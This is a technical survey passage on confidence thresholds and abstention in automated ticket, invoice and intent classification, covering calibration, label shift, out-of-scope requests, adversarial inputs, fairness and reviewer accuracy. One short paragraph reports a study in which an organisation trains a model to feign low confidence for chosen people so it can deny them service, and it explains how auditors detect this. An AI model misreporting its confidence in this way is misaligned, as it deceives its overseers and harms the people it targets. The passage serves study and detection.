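The most detailed figures on automation come from Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, who used 47,837 public IT tickets in eight queues. Gupta assumed that a misrouted ticket costs as much as five reviews. The table shows results on 9,567 test tickets for logistic regression, a simple classifier based on how often words and word pairs occur:

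| Cut-off | Routed automatically | Accuracy of routed tickets | Cost per ticket, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

With these costs Chow's cut-off is 0.80, but 0.60 gave the lowest cost because the model's scores understated its accuracy. The table implies that the model was right on about 84% of tickets scoring between 0.60 and 0.70 and about 73% of those scoring between 0.50 and 0.60, so a true 80% chance of being right corresponds to a raw score of roughly 0.60. Here too, a change of model calls for a new cut-off. For DistilBERT, trained on the same tickets, the best of the five cut-offs was 0.90, which automated about 77% of tickets at about 96% accuracy.

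Gupta also prompted four small language models to choose the queue. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right on 47.7% of a sample of 1,000 tickets, compared with 87.9% for DistilBERT. GPT-4o-mini, when given examples, gave a confidence of 1.00 for every ticket. After recalibration, a cut-off of 0.80 sent every ticket to review in seven of the eight set-ups. In the eighth, Haiku routed 19 tickets, all correctly. The comparison favours DistilBERT, which was trained on 33,486 labelled tickets, while the prompts contained only the queue names and at most three examples of each. Names such as "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project" don't make clear which tickets belong in those queues.

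Tuggener and colleagues found that a linear classifier based on short strings of letters beat two fine-tuned language models on the banking tickets. It classified 78.1% of test tickets correctly after 17 seconds of training, while the better language model reached 75.9% after about 12 hours. Jargon may be part of the reason. Tickets that mention "pain", the name of a family of payment messages, almost always belong to the payments queue, but the language model got only 88% of them right. If the classifier answers "payments" and the ticket contains "pain", the answer deserves more trust than its score alone would justify.

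Tuggener and colleagues' final system combined three classifiers and was right 79.6% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.036, compared with 0.34 for the linear classifier alone. On about 2,000 tickets from the following six months, its accuracy was 78.0%. These results are encouraging for using a threshold, but they don't report what share of tickets the system could route at any given accuracy, and they leave the rule for automation to future work. They measured calibration only on the original test tickets, and the average is a poor guide to calibration in the small queues, since a queue with fewer than 100 tickets would have about 20 or fewer in the test.

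An earlier system shows how a company might choose a cut-off without knowing the cost of an error. Mandal and colleagues built an email dispatcher at IBM that assigned over 40,000 emails a month for three service providers. Audit logs showed that human dispatchers chose the right team about 85% of the time, so the developers picked a confidence threshold with an expected accuracy of at least 85%. In tests on three email archives, the classifiers assigned 93% to 94% of the emails with an accuracy of 86% to 90%. Adding hand-written rules raised the share of emails assigned to between 93% and 98%, and the accuracy to between 89% and 93%. The rules covered newly created teams and the many small teams that the developers had left out of the training data. These small teams made up more than 80% of all teams but together received only a few percent of the emails.

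Matching human accuracy on average is a loose standard, because the classifier can be much less accurate on tickets just above the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.50, Gupta's classifier was right on 92.1% of routed tickets but on only about 73% of those just above the cut-off. However, human mistakes justify a lower cut-off. Under Lonkar's rule from the previous section, if a misrouted ticket costs as much as five reviews and people misroute 15% of what they review, the cut-off falls from 0.80 to 1 − 0.15 − 1/5 = 0.65.

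### Rare tickets in common queues

In a 2020 account of its ticket software, SAP explains why a classifier can have good overall accuracy and still handle rare requests poorly. The dominant categories usually hold 70% to 80% of tickets, and the classifier almost always puts rare tickets into one of them. The software lets a company test different cut-offs on held-back tickets. In SAP's example with 4,000 tickets, a cut-off of 0.7 raised accuracy from 64% to 83% and automated 54% of predictions. The company is supposed to decide which categories matter most and then choose one cut-off that suits them.

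A separate cut-off for the rare category would not solve this problem. If the classifier labels every request for a building pass "hardware", it never predicts "building pass", so that cut-off never applies. The company would have to raise the cut-off for "hardware", which would also send genuine hardware tickets to review. It may do better to add a feature that separates the two categories, such as the word "badge", or more examples of the rare category.

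Gupta's errors were similarly concentrated. The three most common types were all tickets from other queues routed to Hardware, and together they made up about a third of the errors. A stricter cut-off for Hardware might therefore have helped, but Gupta tested only global cut-offs.

### When an outage changes the mix

A classifier's score depends partly on how common each queue was in its training data. Suppose 90% of the training tickets were about billing and 10% about access, and the classifier gives a new ticket a billing score of 0.9. During an outage, half of the tickets are about access. If the scores were calibrated for the old mix, and tickets within each queue look the same as before, the corrected score for queue k is

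corrected score = s_k × (new share of k / old share of k) / total,

where s_k is the raw score for queue k and the total adds up the same product for every queue. For this ticket, the products are:

billing: 0.9 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.5

access: 0.1 × 0.5/0.1 = 0.5

The total is 1, so the chance that the ticket is about billing is only 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 on the raw score would still accept that answer.

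With two queues, it is easier to work with odds. The change of mix divides the odds of billing by nine. A corrected score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the raw odds have to be 81 to 1, which is a raw score of 81/82, or about 0.988. The table shows what happens to other scores:

| Classifier's answer | Raw score | Corrected score for that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Billing | 0.90 | 0.50 |
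| Billing | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Billing | 0.988 | 0.90 |
| Access | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Access | 0.80 | 0.97 |

So the right cut-off rises for billing and falls to 0.5 for access. If the company reacted to the outage by raising the cut-off to 0.988 for both queues, it would send almost every access ticket to review, just when those tickets are most numerous. Correcting the scores can also change which queue is more likely. For example, a ticket with a raw billing score of 0.80 now has a 69% chance of being about access. With more than two queues, a table of cut-offs can only approximate the correction, because the corrected score depends on the scores for all the queues.

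The company also needs to know the new mix. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, estimate it from unlabelled tickets with a method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. The method starts with the old shares, corrects the scores of recent tickets, takes the average corrected score for each queue as that queue's new share, and repeats until the shares settle. Suppose half of the tickets during the outage have a billing score of 0.988 and the other half have 0.5. The estimated share of billing goes from 90% to 74%, 60%, 54% and 51%, and settles at 50%, with the two scores corrected to 0.9 and 0.1.

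The first hour of an outage may not supply enough tickets for this. A dispatcher that handles 40,000 emails a month receives about 55 an hour. Even if someone knew the right queue for all 55, an estimate of a share of one half would be accurate only to within about 13 percentage points. Estimates at the two ends of that range would change a raw billing score of 0.988 to 0.84 or 0.94 instead of 0.90.

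The correction also assumes label shift, meaning that only each queue's share of tickets changes. An epidemic fits this assumption if more people fall ill but their symptoms stay the same. An outage fits it less well because most of the new access tickets describe the same fault, perhaps in words that were rare in earlier access tickets. The corrected scores may therefore still be wrong.

### Thresholds fixed on old data

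Shrikumar and colleagues build a general method for abstention on this correction. The system first calibrates its scores and adapts them to the new mix. It then treats the scores as estimates of the unknown right answers, calculates how much abstaining on particular cases would improve a chosen performance measure, and abstains where the estimated gain is greatest. If the measure is accuracy, it abstains on the cases with the lowest corrected top scores, so for ticket routing the method amounts to a global threshold on the corrected top score.

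They criticise the class-by-class search of Fumera, Roli and Giacinto because it chooses thresholds that worked on old data, and these need not suit a new mix. To test this, they trained classifiers on equal numbers of positive and negative cases and then made negative cases twice as common. The table gives results for film reviews. Each figure is the share of positive cases the classifier found while wrongly flagging 1% of negative ones. Without abstention it found 35.7%:

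| Method | 15% abstention, old scores | 15% abstention, adapted scores | 30% abstention, old scores | 30% abstention, adapted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest top probability | 39.1% | 43.2% | 44.3% | 55.5% |
| Class thresholds set on old data | 44.1% | 49.3% | 69.8% | 58.7% |
| Largest estimated gain | 49.6% | 52.4% | 62.3% | 70.7% |

Adapting the scores helped the first and last methods at both levels of abstention. But the old thresholds did better than you would expect from the criticism. With 30% abstention and unadapted scores, they came within a point of the best result, and on a second test with photographs of cats and dogs they matched it. They did worse with adapted scores at 30% abstention, so a company that starts correcting its scores should also choose its thresholds again. None of the tests used tickets, and the mix changed much less than it would in an outage.

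### Tickets that belong to no queue

Correcting the mix cannot help with a request that fits no queue, because the correction only redistributes probability among the existing queues. Researchers usually study this problem with short requests to chatbots, and call the purpose of a request its intent. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test, now called CLINC150. It contains 22,500 requests with 150 intents, such as transferring money or asking for a day off, and 1,200 that fit none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Paid contributors wrote both kinds, so the out-of-scope requests resemble the others in style and often in topic.

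With a single cut-off on its top probability, BERT identified the intent of 96.2% of in-scope requests but caught only 52.3% of out-of-scope ones. Training BERT to treat "out of scope" as one more intent caught 40.3% with 100 out-of-scope examples and 59.2% with 250. The cut-off may have been too low partly because Larson and colleagues chose it on data in which 3% of requests were out of scope, compared with 18% in the test. When out-of-scope requests are rare, a strict cut-off mostly rejects good answers, so choosing the cut-off by overall score will favour a lenient one.

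Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, replaced the single cut-off with a separate limit for each intent:

1. Train BERT on the known intents and use it to turn each request into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space.
2. For each intent, average the points of its training examples to find a centre.
3. Learn a radius for each intent from the distances between its examples and the centre.
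4. Reject a new request if it lies outside every radius. Otherwise, assign it to the nearest centre.

An intent that people express in many ways can thus have a wider radius than one they nearly always phrase alike. The method needs no out-of-scope examples. It learns the radius by minimising the average gap between the radius and the examples' distances from the centre. Each example outside the radius increases it by as much as each example inside reduces it, so in theory the radius settles where half of the examples are outside. In practice, the radii must have included more than half of the new requests with known intents. When three quarters of the CLINC150 intents were known, rejecting half of those requests would have limited accuracy to about 70%, but the paper reports 86.3%.

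A later paper from the same group, *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022), compares this method with others that also use BERT. The researchers hid some of the intents during training and counted requests with those intents as out of scope in the test. The table gives the average accuracy when 25%, 50% and 75% of the intents were known:

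| Rule for rejecting a request | Bank customers' questions | CLINC150 | Programming questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability below 0.5 | 60.3% | 65.4% | 51.5% |
| Separate probability threshold for each intent | 74.6% | 85.7% | 70.7% |
| Few similar training examples nearby | 71.7% | 86.0% | 44.9% |
| Separate radius for each intent | 80.1% | 87.3% | 85.4% |
| Separate radius, with training that separates intents better | 81.3% | 88.3% | 86.8% |

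The separate limits look far better than the single one, but nobody tuned the single cut-off of 0.5, and a higher cut-off would have rejected more of the unknown requests. Unknown requests made up between about 40% and 80% of the CLINC150 test, a much larger share than most support desks would see. The table also lacks a version of the distance method with the same radius for every intent, which would show how much the separate radii contribute.

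These comparisons depend heavily on how well researchers set up the competing methods. In the first paper, separate radii beat separate probability thresholds on CLINC150 by about ten percentage points on average. In the second, the lead shrank to under two points, almost entirely because the probability thresholds did better.

A separate radius for each intent is again equivalent to a fixed threshold on a corrected score. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, make this correction explicitly by dividing each distance by the radius that applies to it. They accept a request if the smallest ratio is at most 1. A request at a distance of 3 from a centre is outside a radius of 2 (ratio 1.5) but inside a radius of 5 (ratio 0.6). They also give each intent two centres, since people may express the same intent in quite different ways.

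### What language models change

Language models can recognise an out-of-scope request from the names of the intents alone. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of CLINC150 intents and let it answer that none applied. They compared it with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, which they trained on labelled examples. Haiku caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests and RoBERTa caught 58.1%, but Haiku was right on only 89.2% of in-scope requests, compared with 96.0% for RoBERTa.

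Whether RoBERTa or Haiku makes fewer mistakes depends on the share of requests that are out of scope. In the test, that share was 18% and their overall accuracies were almost equal. They would be equal at about 20%. If only 5% of requests were out of scope, RoBERTa would be wrong on about 6% of all requests and Haiku on about 11%.

Some of these mistakes only cause an unnecessary review. The published figures imply the following counts for the 5,500 test requests:

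| Model | Rejected as out of scope | Of these, actually in scope | Errors among accepted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | about 590 | about 10 | about 590 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 1,010 | about 160 | about 470 |

Haiku let through about 120 fewer errors than RoBERTa but sent about 420 more requests to review. RoBERTa would match Haiku if a confidence threshold sent another 420 of its requests to review and 120 of those were errors. That seems achievable, since many out-of-scope requests probably get low confidence scores, but Rodrigues and Vas didn't test it.

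The language model's advantage is much clearer when the categories change. Rodrigues and Vas divided the intents into two sets of 75 and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 96.8% on that set and 0% on the second, because it could only choose intents it had been trained on. No threshold can correct this, although a very strict one could send the requests to a person. Haiku scored about 94% on both sets when given the names of the intents in each set.

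A support desk that adds a queue could therefore use a language model until it has enough labelled tickets to retrain its classifier. This should work best if the queue's name or a written definition makes clear what belongs in it. The same version of Haiku that did well with CLINC150's descriptive names was right on fewer than half of Gupta's tickets.

### No direct comparison on real tickets

No published study appears to compare a global threshold with an input-dependent one on real support tickets at equal coverage. Gupta, SAP and the developers of the IBM dispatcher all used global thresholds, though the dispatcher's rules could override the classifier for particular teams. The studies that set a separate threshold for each intent used short questions and did not include outages or reorganised queues. The closest evidence on thresholds is Brom and Weigang's test with 59 intents, described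 earlier, in which separate thresholds often missed their accuracy target.

A company with an archive of tickets could itself compare a global cut-off on the raw score, separate cut-offs for each queue, and a global cut-off on scores corrected for the current mix, with each method sending the same share of tickets to review. It would replay the tickets in the order they arrived, including those from past outages, and set each threshold using only tickets that staff had closed by that point in the replay. The archive usually records which team resolved each ticket, so the company would have labels even for tickets that nobody reviewed. Those labels would miss some errors, because a team that receives the wrong ticket sometimes solves the problem without passing it on.

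## What goes wrong when difficulty is misjudged?

A threshold that varies with difficulty relies on an estimate of how likely each answer is to be wrong. That estimate can fail by accident, as some novelty scores did on photographs of textures, but people may also try to distort it. Even when the estimate is accurate, the threshold can make some customers wait longer than others or send reviewers more cases than they can handle. Reviewers may also be no more accurate than the system on the cases they receive.

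### Inputs chosen to mislead the system

A fraudster may send a forged invoice in a known supplier's layout so that it looks familiar. Someone who wants to cause delay may instead send hundreds of strange documents so that genuine invoices wait behind them. A stricter threshold for unfamiliar inputs does not help catch the forgery, and it lengthens the delay by sending more of the strange documents to review. Altered inputs can also steer cases to a less accurate reviewer, according to *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025).

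Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, asked what a system can promise when an attacker who knows the classifier chooses its inputs. A system that judges each input separately can promise very little, because an attacker who finds one confident mistake can repeat it indefinitely. Their algorithm, Rejectron, therefore looks at a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before it decides which ones to answer:

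1. Fit a classifier that makes no errors on the labelled training examples.
2. Search for another classifier of the same kind that gives the same answers on the training examples but different answers on as much of the batch as possible.
3. Reject the inputs on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees on more than a share ε of the batch.

The search also considers the correct rule, because that rule fits the training examples too. So when the search stops, the first classifier differs from the correct rule on at most a fraction ε of the batch, whatever the attacker sent. The algorithm rejects few ordinary inputs because they resemble the training examples, on which all these classifiers agree.

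With n training examples and a batch of the same size, there is a value of ε for which both the errors and the rejections of ordinary inputs stay, with probability 1 − δ, below

√((2d/n) × log₂ 2n) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that this kind of classifier can label in every possible combination. A linear classifier with nine features has a VC dimension of 10, so at 95% confidence its bound is 16.9% with 10,000 examples, 5.9% with 100,000 and 2.0% with a million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of classifier, no method can do much better.

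The guarantee assumes that the right answer to a given input never changes, and that some classifier of the chosen kind is always right. If the best classifier of that kind may be wrong on 2% of inputs, no method can guarantee that both the error rate and the false rejection rate stay below √(0.02/8) = 5%. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many of the attacker's inputs go to review, so if the attacker supplies 40% of the batch, reviewers may receive that entire 40%.

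In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten letters. For each letter, a simulated attacker took one misclassified image and made 3,000 copies, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain, had an error rate of 76.8%. This figure must refer only to the altered letters, since SelectiveNet made almost no errors on ordinary ones. A simplified version of the batch method, which trains a model to tell new inputs from training examples, kept both errors and false rejections low.

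There is a trade-off between rejecting fewer ordinary inputs and making fewer errors. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), halving the share of ordinary inputs that the system may reject doubles the bound on its errors.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge a fixed price for each abstention, as Chow did. Their system considers every rule that fits the training examples and abstains where this most reduces the worst possible loss. If an abstention costs α times as much as an error, the average loss is at most

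α × (share of altered inputs) + (2d × log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ))/n.

Suppose an error costs as much as 20 reviews, d is 10, and an attacker alters 10,000 of 100,000 inputs. With 100,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the total loss is at most 10,000 reviews for the altered inputs plus the equivalent of about 7,100 more. A company that knew which inputs were altered and abstained on all of them would also pay for those 10,000 reviews. This bound is much tighter than Rejectron's because it limits the total cost instead of limiting errors and false rejections separately.

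### Attacks on one case at a time

A support desk can't wait for a large batch of tickets before it answers. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study inputs that arrive one at a time, some of them added by an attacker. The system learns the right answer after each decision. In their simplest example, numbers above an unknown cut-off are positive and the rest are negative. The system abstains on any number between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive. It never makes a mistake, and in a sequence of a million inputs it abstains on at most about 28 ordinary ones on average, however many the attacker adds.

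With more complicated rules, this strategy can lead to far too many abstentions, so the system sometimes has to risk an answer. It works out how much uncertainty about the rule would remain if each of the two possible answers were right. If a lot would remain in both cases, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more uncertainty, because it would learn a lot if that answer turned out to be wrong.

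If the system knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, this method makes at most about d² × log T mistakes in T inputs and abstains on at most 6d ordinary inputs on average. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues improved on this in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026). For d = 10 and a million inputs, their method lowers the limit on mistakes from about 1,380 to 480 and abstains on at most two ordinary inputs on average.

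Companies rarely know that distribution. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee that doesn't require knowing it and that holds for every kind of classifier with a finite VC dimension. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off. If the number of mistakes grows like T^α, the number of false abstentions must grow like d × T^(1 − α) in the worst case. In the same example, balancing the two evenly gives roughly 3,200 of each, ignoring constant factors.

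This result assumes that the attacker chooses all the inputs in advance. If the attacker can react to the system's decisions, the new guarantees cover only some kinds of classifier. For a linear classifier with nine features, the bound is in the billions, which is too large to be useful for a million inputs.

All these results for single inputs treat abstaining on an attacker's input as free, but a company has to pay someone to review that input. If an attacker sends many of them, the company can limit how many reviews one sender can trigger and put the rest in a separate queue. It can also search the day's traffic for clusters of nearly identical inputs. For a forged invoice, the company needs to check something the forger doesn't control, for example by phoning the supplier to confirm new bank details.

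The organisation that runs the system can also abuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that an organisation can train a model to report low confidence for chosen people, then cite caution as the reason to deny them service, while the model's accuracy for everyone else stays the same. An auditor can detect this by checking calibration, because the model is right about those people more often than its confidence suggests.

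### Some groups wait longer

People can also get worse service without anyone intending it. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three abstention methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer of two classes made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods sent about 10% of all cases to a person, they sent 38% to 48% of the rare class. A customer who writes in a rare language or uses an unusual form may likewise wait longer because their case is more likely to be sent to a person. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that abstention based on confidence disproportionately affects small subgroups, and proposes using evidence from the broader groups they belong to.

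Review rates can differ between groups because some groups get harder cases, rather than because the system is worse for them. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how students will answer mathematics questions. The models abstained on 20% of cases overall. The abstention rate was 19–22% for every gender, but rose from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because older students get harder questions.

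Abstention can also widen the accuracy gaps between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* measured this on five image and text datasets. On a dataset of sentence pairs, abstaining on half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. The systems tested also did substantially worse on the worst group than hypothetical systems that accepted the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them without regard to group.

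In one of the tests, a model that looked for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays learned to rely on the chest tubes that doctors use to treat the condition. It therefore did badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to need a diagnosis.

A system can check for unfair treatment as well as low confidence. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called IFAC and uses it to predict whether people have a high income. IFAC first looks for groups that the classifier treats worse, such as black women in their thirties who work in management. If a person belongs to such a group, IFAC compares the ten most similar white men with the ten most similar people who are not white men. If the white men have high incomes much more often, it flags the prediction as possibly unfair and sends it to a reviewer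 with an explanation.

Both IFAC and ordinary abstention answered about 80% of cases. With ordinary abstention, the share of high earners wrongly classed as low earners differed by 40 percentage points between white men and black women, a wider gap than with no abstention. IFAC reduced the largest gap between groups to 20 points, but its accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for ordinary abstention. The benefit was smaller on a second dataset, about reoffending. IFAC also automatically reverses the least confident flagged predictions if the review budget is too small to cover them all, which is questionable.

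### Equal error rates or equal review rates?

A company usually can't give every group both the same error rate and the same chance of review. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 familiar inputs and 500 of 1,000 hard ones score 0.99, and the rest score 0.91. Suppose reviewers can check 600 inputs in total:

| Policy | Familiar reviewed | Hard reviewed | Familiar error rate | Hard error rate | Errors let through |
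|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 10% | 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 14 |
| Equal review rates | 30% | 30% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 30 |

Equal review rates reduce waiting for people in the hard group, but let through 18 more errors among their cases. Reviewers instead check 200 familiar inputs that were already 99% likely to be right, which prevents only two errors. Equal error rates are therefore usually better when a mistake is hard to undo, such as a wrong refusal of a benefit. Equal review rates make more sense when delay is the main harm and people can easily get mistakes corrected. The company can also shorten the wait for the group it reviews more often by giving that group priority in the queue.

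*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses how UK law applies to systems that advise a human decision-maker and withhold uncertain predictions. Suppose a lender's model often makes uncertain predictions about applicants from an ethnic minority because it has little data on them. Withholding those predictions sends their applications through a slower and less consistent process. The paper argues that this could be indirect discrimination, even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

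The lender could defend the threshold as a proportionate way to avoid wrong decisions. It would need evidence that people decide those cases better, and a court would ask about less harmful alternatives, such as recalibrating the scores, setting thresholds for each group, or showing the prediction with a warning. Collecting more data on the group addresses the cause, since it can reduce both errors and reviews. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstention must not replace this data collection.

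### Hard cases that arrive together

Unfamiliar inputs often come all at once, for example when a company buys a competitor and inherits its suppliers. The numbers in this example are invented. An accounts department normally gets 1,000 invoices a day. The system has a 99.5% chance of being right on 900 of them and an 85% chance on the other 100, and staff can review 100 a day. One day, 500 invoices from new suppliers arrive as well, each with a 92% chance of being right. The company can keep its limit of 1% errors among automatic answers, using a plain cut-off, or keep to its budget of 100 reviews:

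| Policy | Accepted automatically | Expected errors among them | Error rate | Reviewed that day | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error limit of 1% | 900 | 4.5 | 0.5% | 100 | 500 |
| Budget of 100 reviews | 1,400 | 44.5 | 3.2% | 100 | 0 |

With the error limit, 500 invoices are left over at the end of the day. If staff can fit in 20 extra reviews a day, clearing them takes 25 working days. If new suppliers keep sending 500 a day, the queue keeps growing. With the fixed budget there is no backlog, but the system lets through about ten times as many errors as usual.

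Chow's rule can help to choose between them. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, checking a new supplier's invoice prevents an average loss equal to the cost of 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 reviews, so overtime is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.6 times as much as normal work. If staff are so scarce that a review effectively costs twice as much as usual, the cut-off falls from 0.95 to 1 − 2/20 = 0.90, and the system should accept these invoices. A shortage of reviewers is thus a reason to lower the threshold, unless the company has promised a fixed error rate.

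A cut-off that normally sends the right number of cases to review can still exceed the review budget. Lenders and colleagues, like many researchers, use held-out data to choose a cut-off that sends a certain share of cases to review, which works only while the mix of cases stays the same. In the example, a cut-off of 0.95 sends 10% of invoices to review on a normal day and 40% after the takeover. To stay within a budget, the software has to rank the waiting cases and send people the ones with the largest expected loss first.

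Companies can also separate urgent cases from those that can wait. An invoice due in 30 days can stay in the queue for a week, but a customer who can't log in needs help now. If 300 customers report the same login outage, a person can read a few of the tickets and route the rest together.

### Reviewers also find hard cases hard

Abstaining improves an answer only if the reviewer is more likely to be right than the system on that same input. By Lonkar's rule from the section on documents, with E and R as the costs of an error and a review, review is worthwhile when

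(h − p) × E > R.

Here p and h are the chances that the answer is right before and after review, and h can vary with the input. In this invented example, an error costs as much as 20 reviews:

| Page | System right | Right after review | Loss prevented, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, new layout | 90% | 99% | 1.8 |
| Faded handwriting | 80% | 84% | 0.8 |

The company should review the printed page but not the faded one, although the system is less confident about the faded one. No cut-off on the system's confidence can send only the printed page to review. One method Pesenti and colleagues tested trains a second model to predict human errors and compares that model's confidence with the system's. For the faded page, asking for a better copy may help more than relying on either the system or a human reviewer.

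A reviewer's accuracy can also depend on which other cases are in the queue. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth ones, without telling them whether their answers were right. The pictures came from cases on which a classifier had abstained, and the researchers varied the share of smooth galaxies. The table shows how often people were right, with the two approximate figures calculated from the overall averages:

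| Smooth galaxies in the queue | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 86% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% |
| 10% | 79% | about 65% |

Participants did worst on whichever kind of case was most common in the queue. Overall accuracy was 75% with an even mix and about 65% with uneven mixes, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the uneven queues, the longer a run of identical answers had lasted, the more often a change of answer was a mistake.

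In studies of baggage screening and mammography, people had the opposite problem and overlooked rare targets. The galaxy study used untrained volunteers, so the effect may differ for experienced staff. Still, a company that changes its threshold also changes the mix of cases its reviewers see, so it should measure their accuracy again. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven.

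Reviewers may also approve the system's drafts without checking them properly. Sargeant and colleagues cite many studies in which people followed a model's wrong recommendations, and report that explanations can make people more likely to agree with a model whether or not it is right. Hiding the draft avoids this but removes useful information and slows the work. They consider it legally safer to show the prediction with a warning, but are unsure whether this leads to better decisions. They also cite a study of lenders who overruled a model, in which most of the lenders' decisions were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage.

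Reviewers who approve drafts without reading them can undo much of the benefit of a stricter threshold. Suppose 10% of the drafts sent to review are wrong. If reviewers read every draft and catch 90% of the errors, 1% of the drafts are still wrong after review. If they approve half of the drafts unread, they catch only 45% of the errors, and 5.5% of the drafts are still wrong.

The company may not notice, because it often uses reviewers' decisions as labels. It would record an error rate of 4.5% instead of 10% and might conclude that the threshold is too strict. To measure how many errors reviewers miss, it can add drafts with deliberate mistakes to the queue and remove those drafts afterwards. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted mistakes, they probably catch between 67% and 89% of such mistakes. The planted mistakes should resemble the system's real ones, because an obvious typing error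 is easier to spot than a plausible amount from the wrong line of an invoice.
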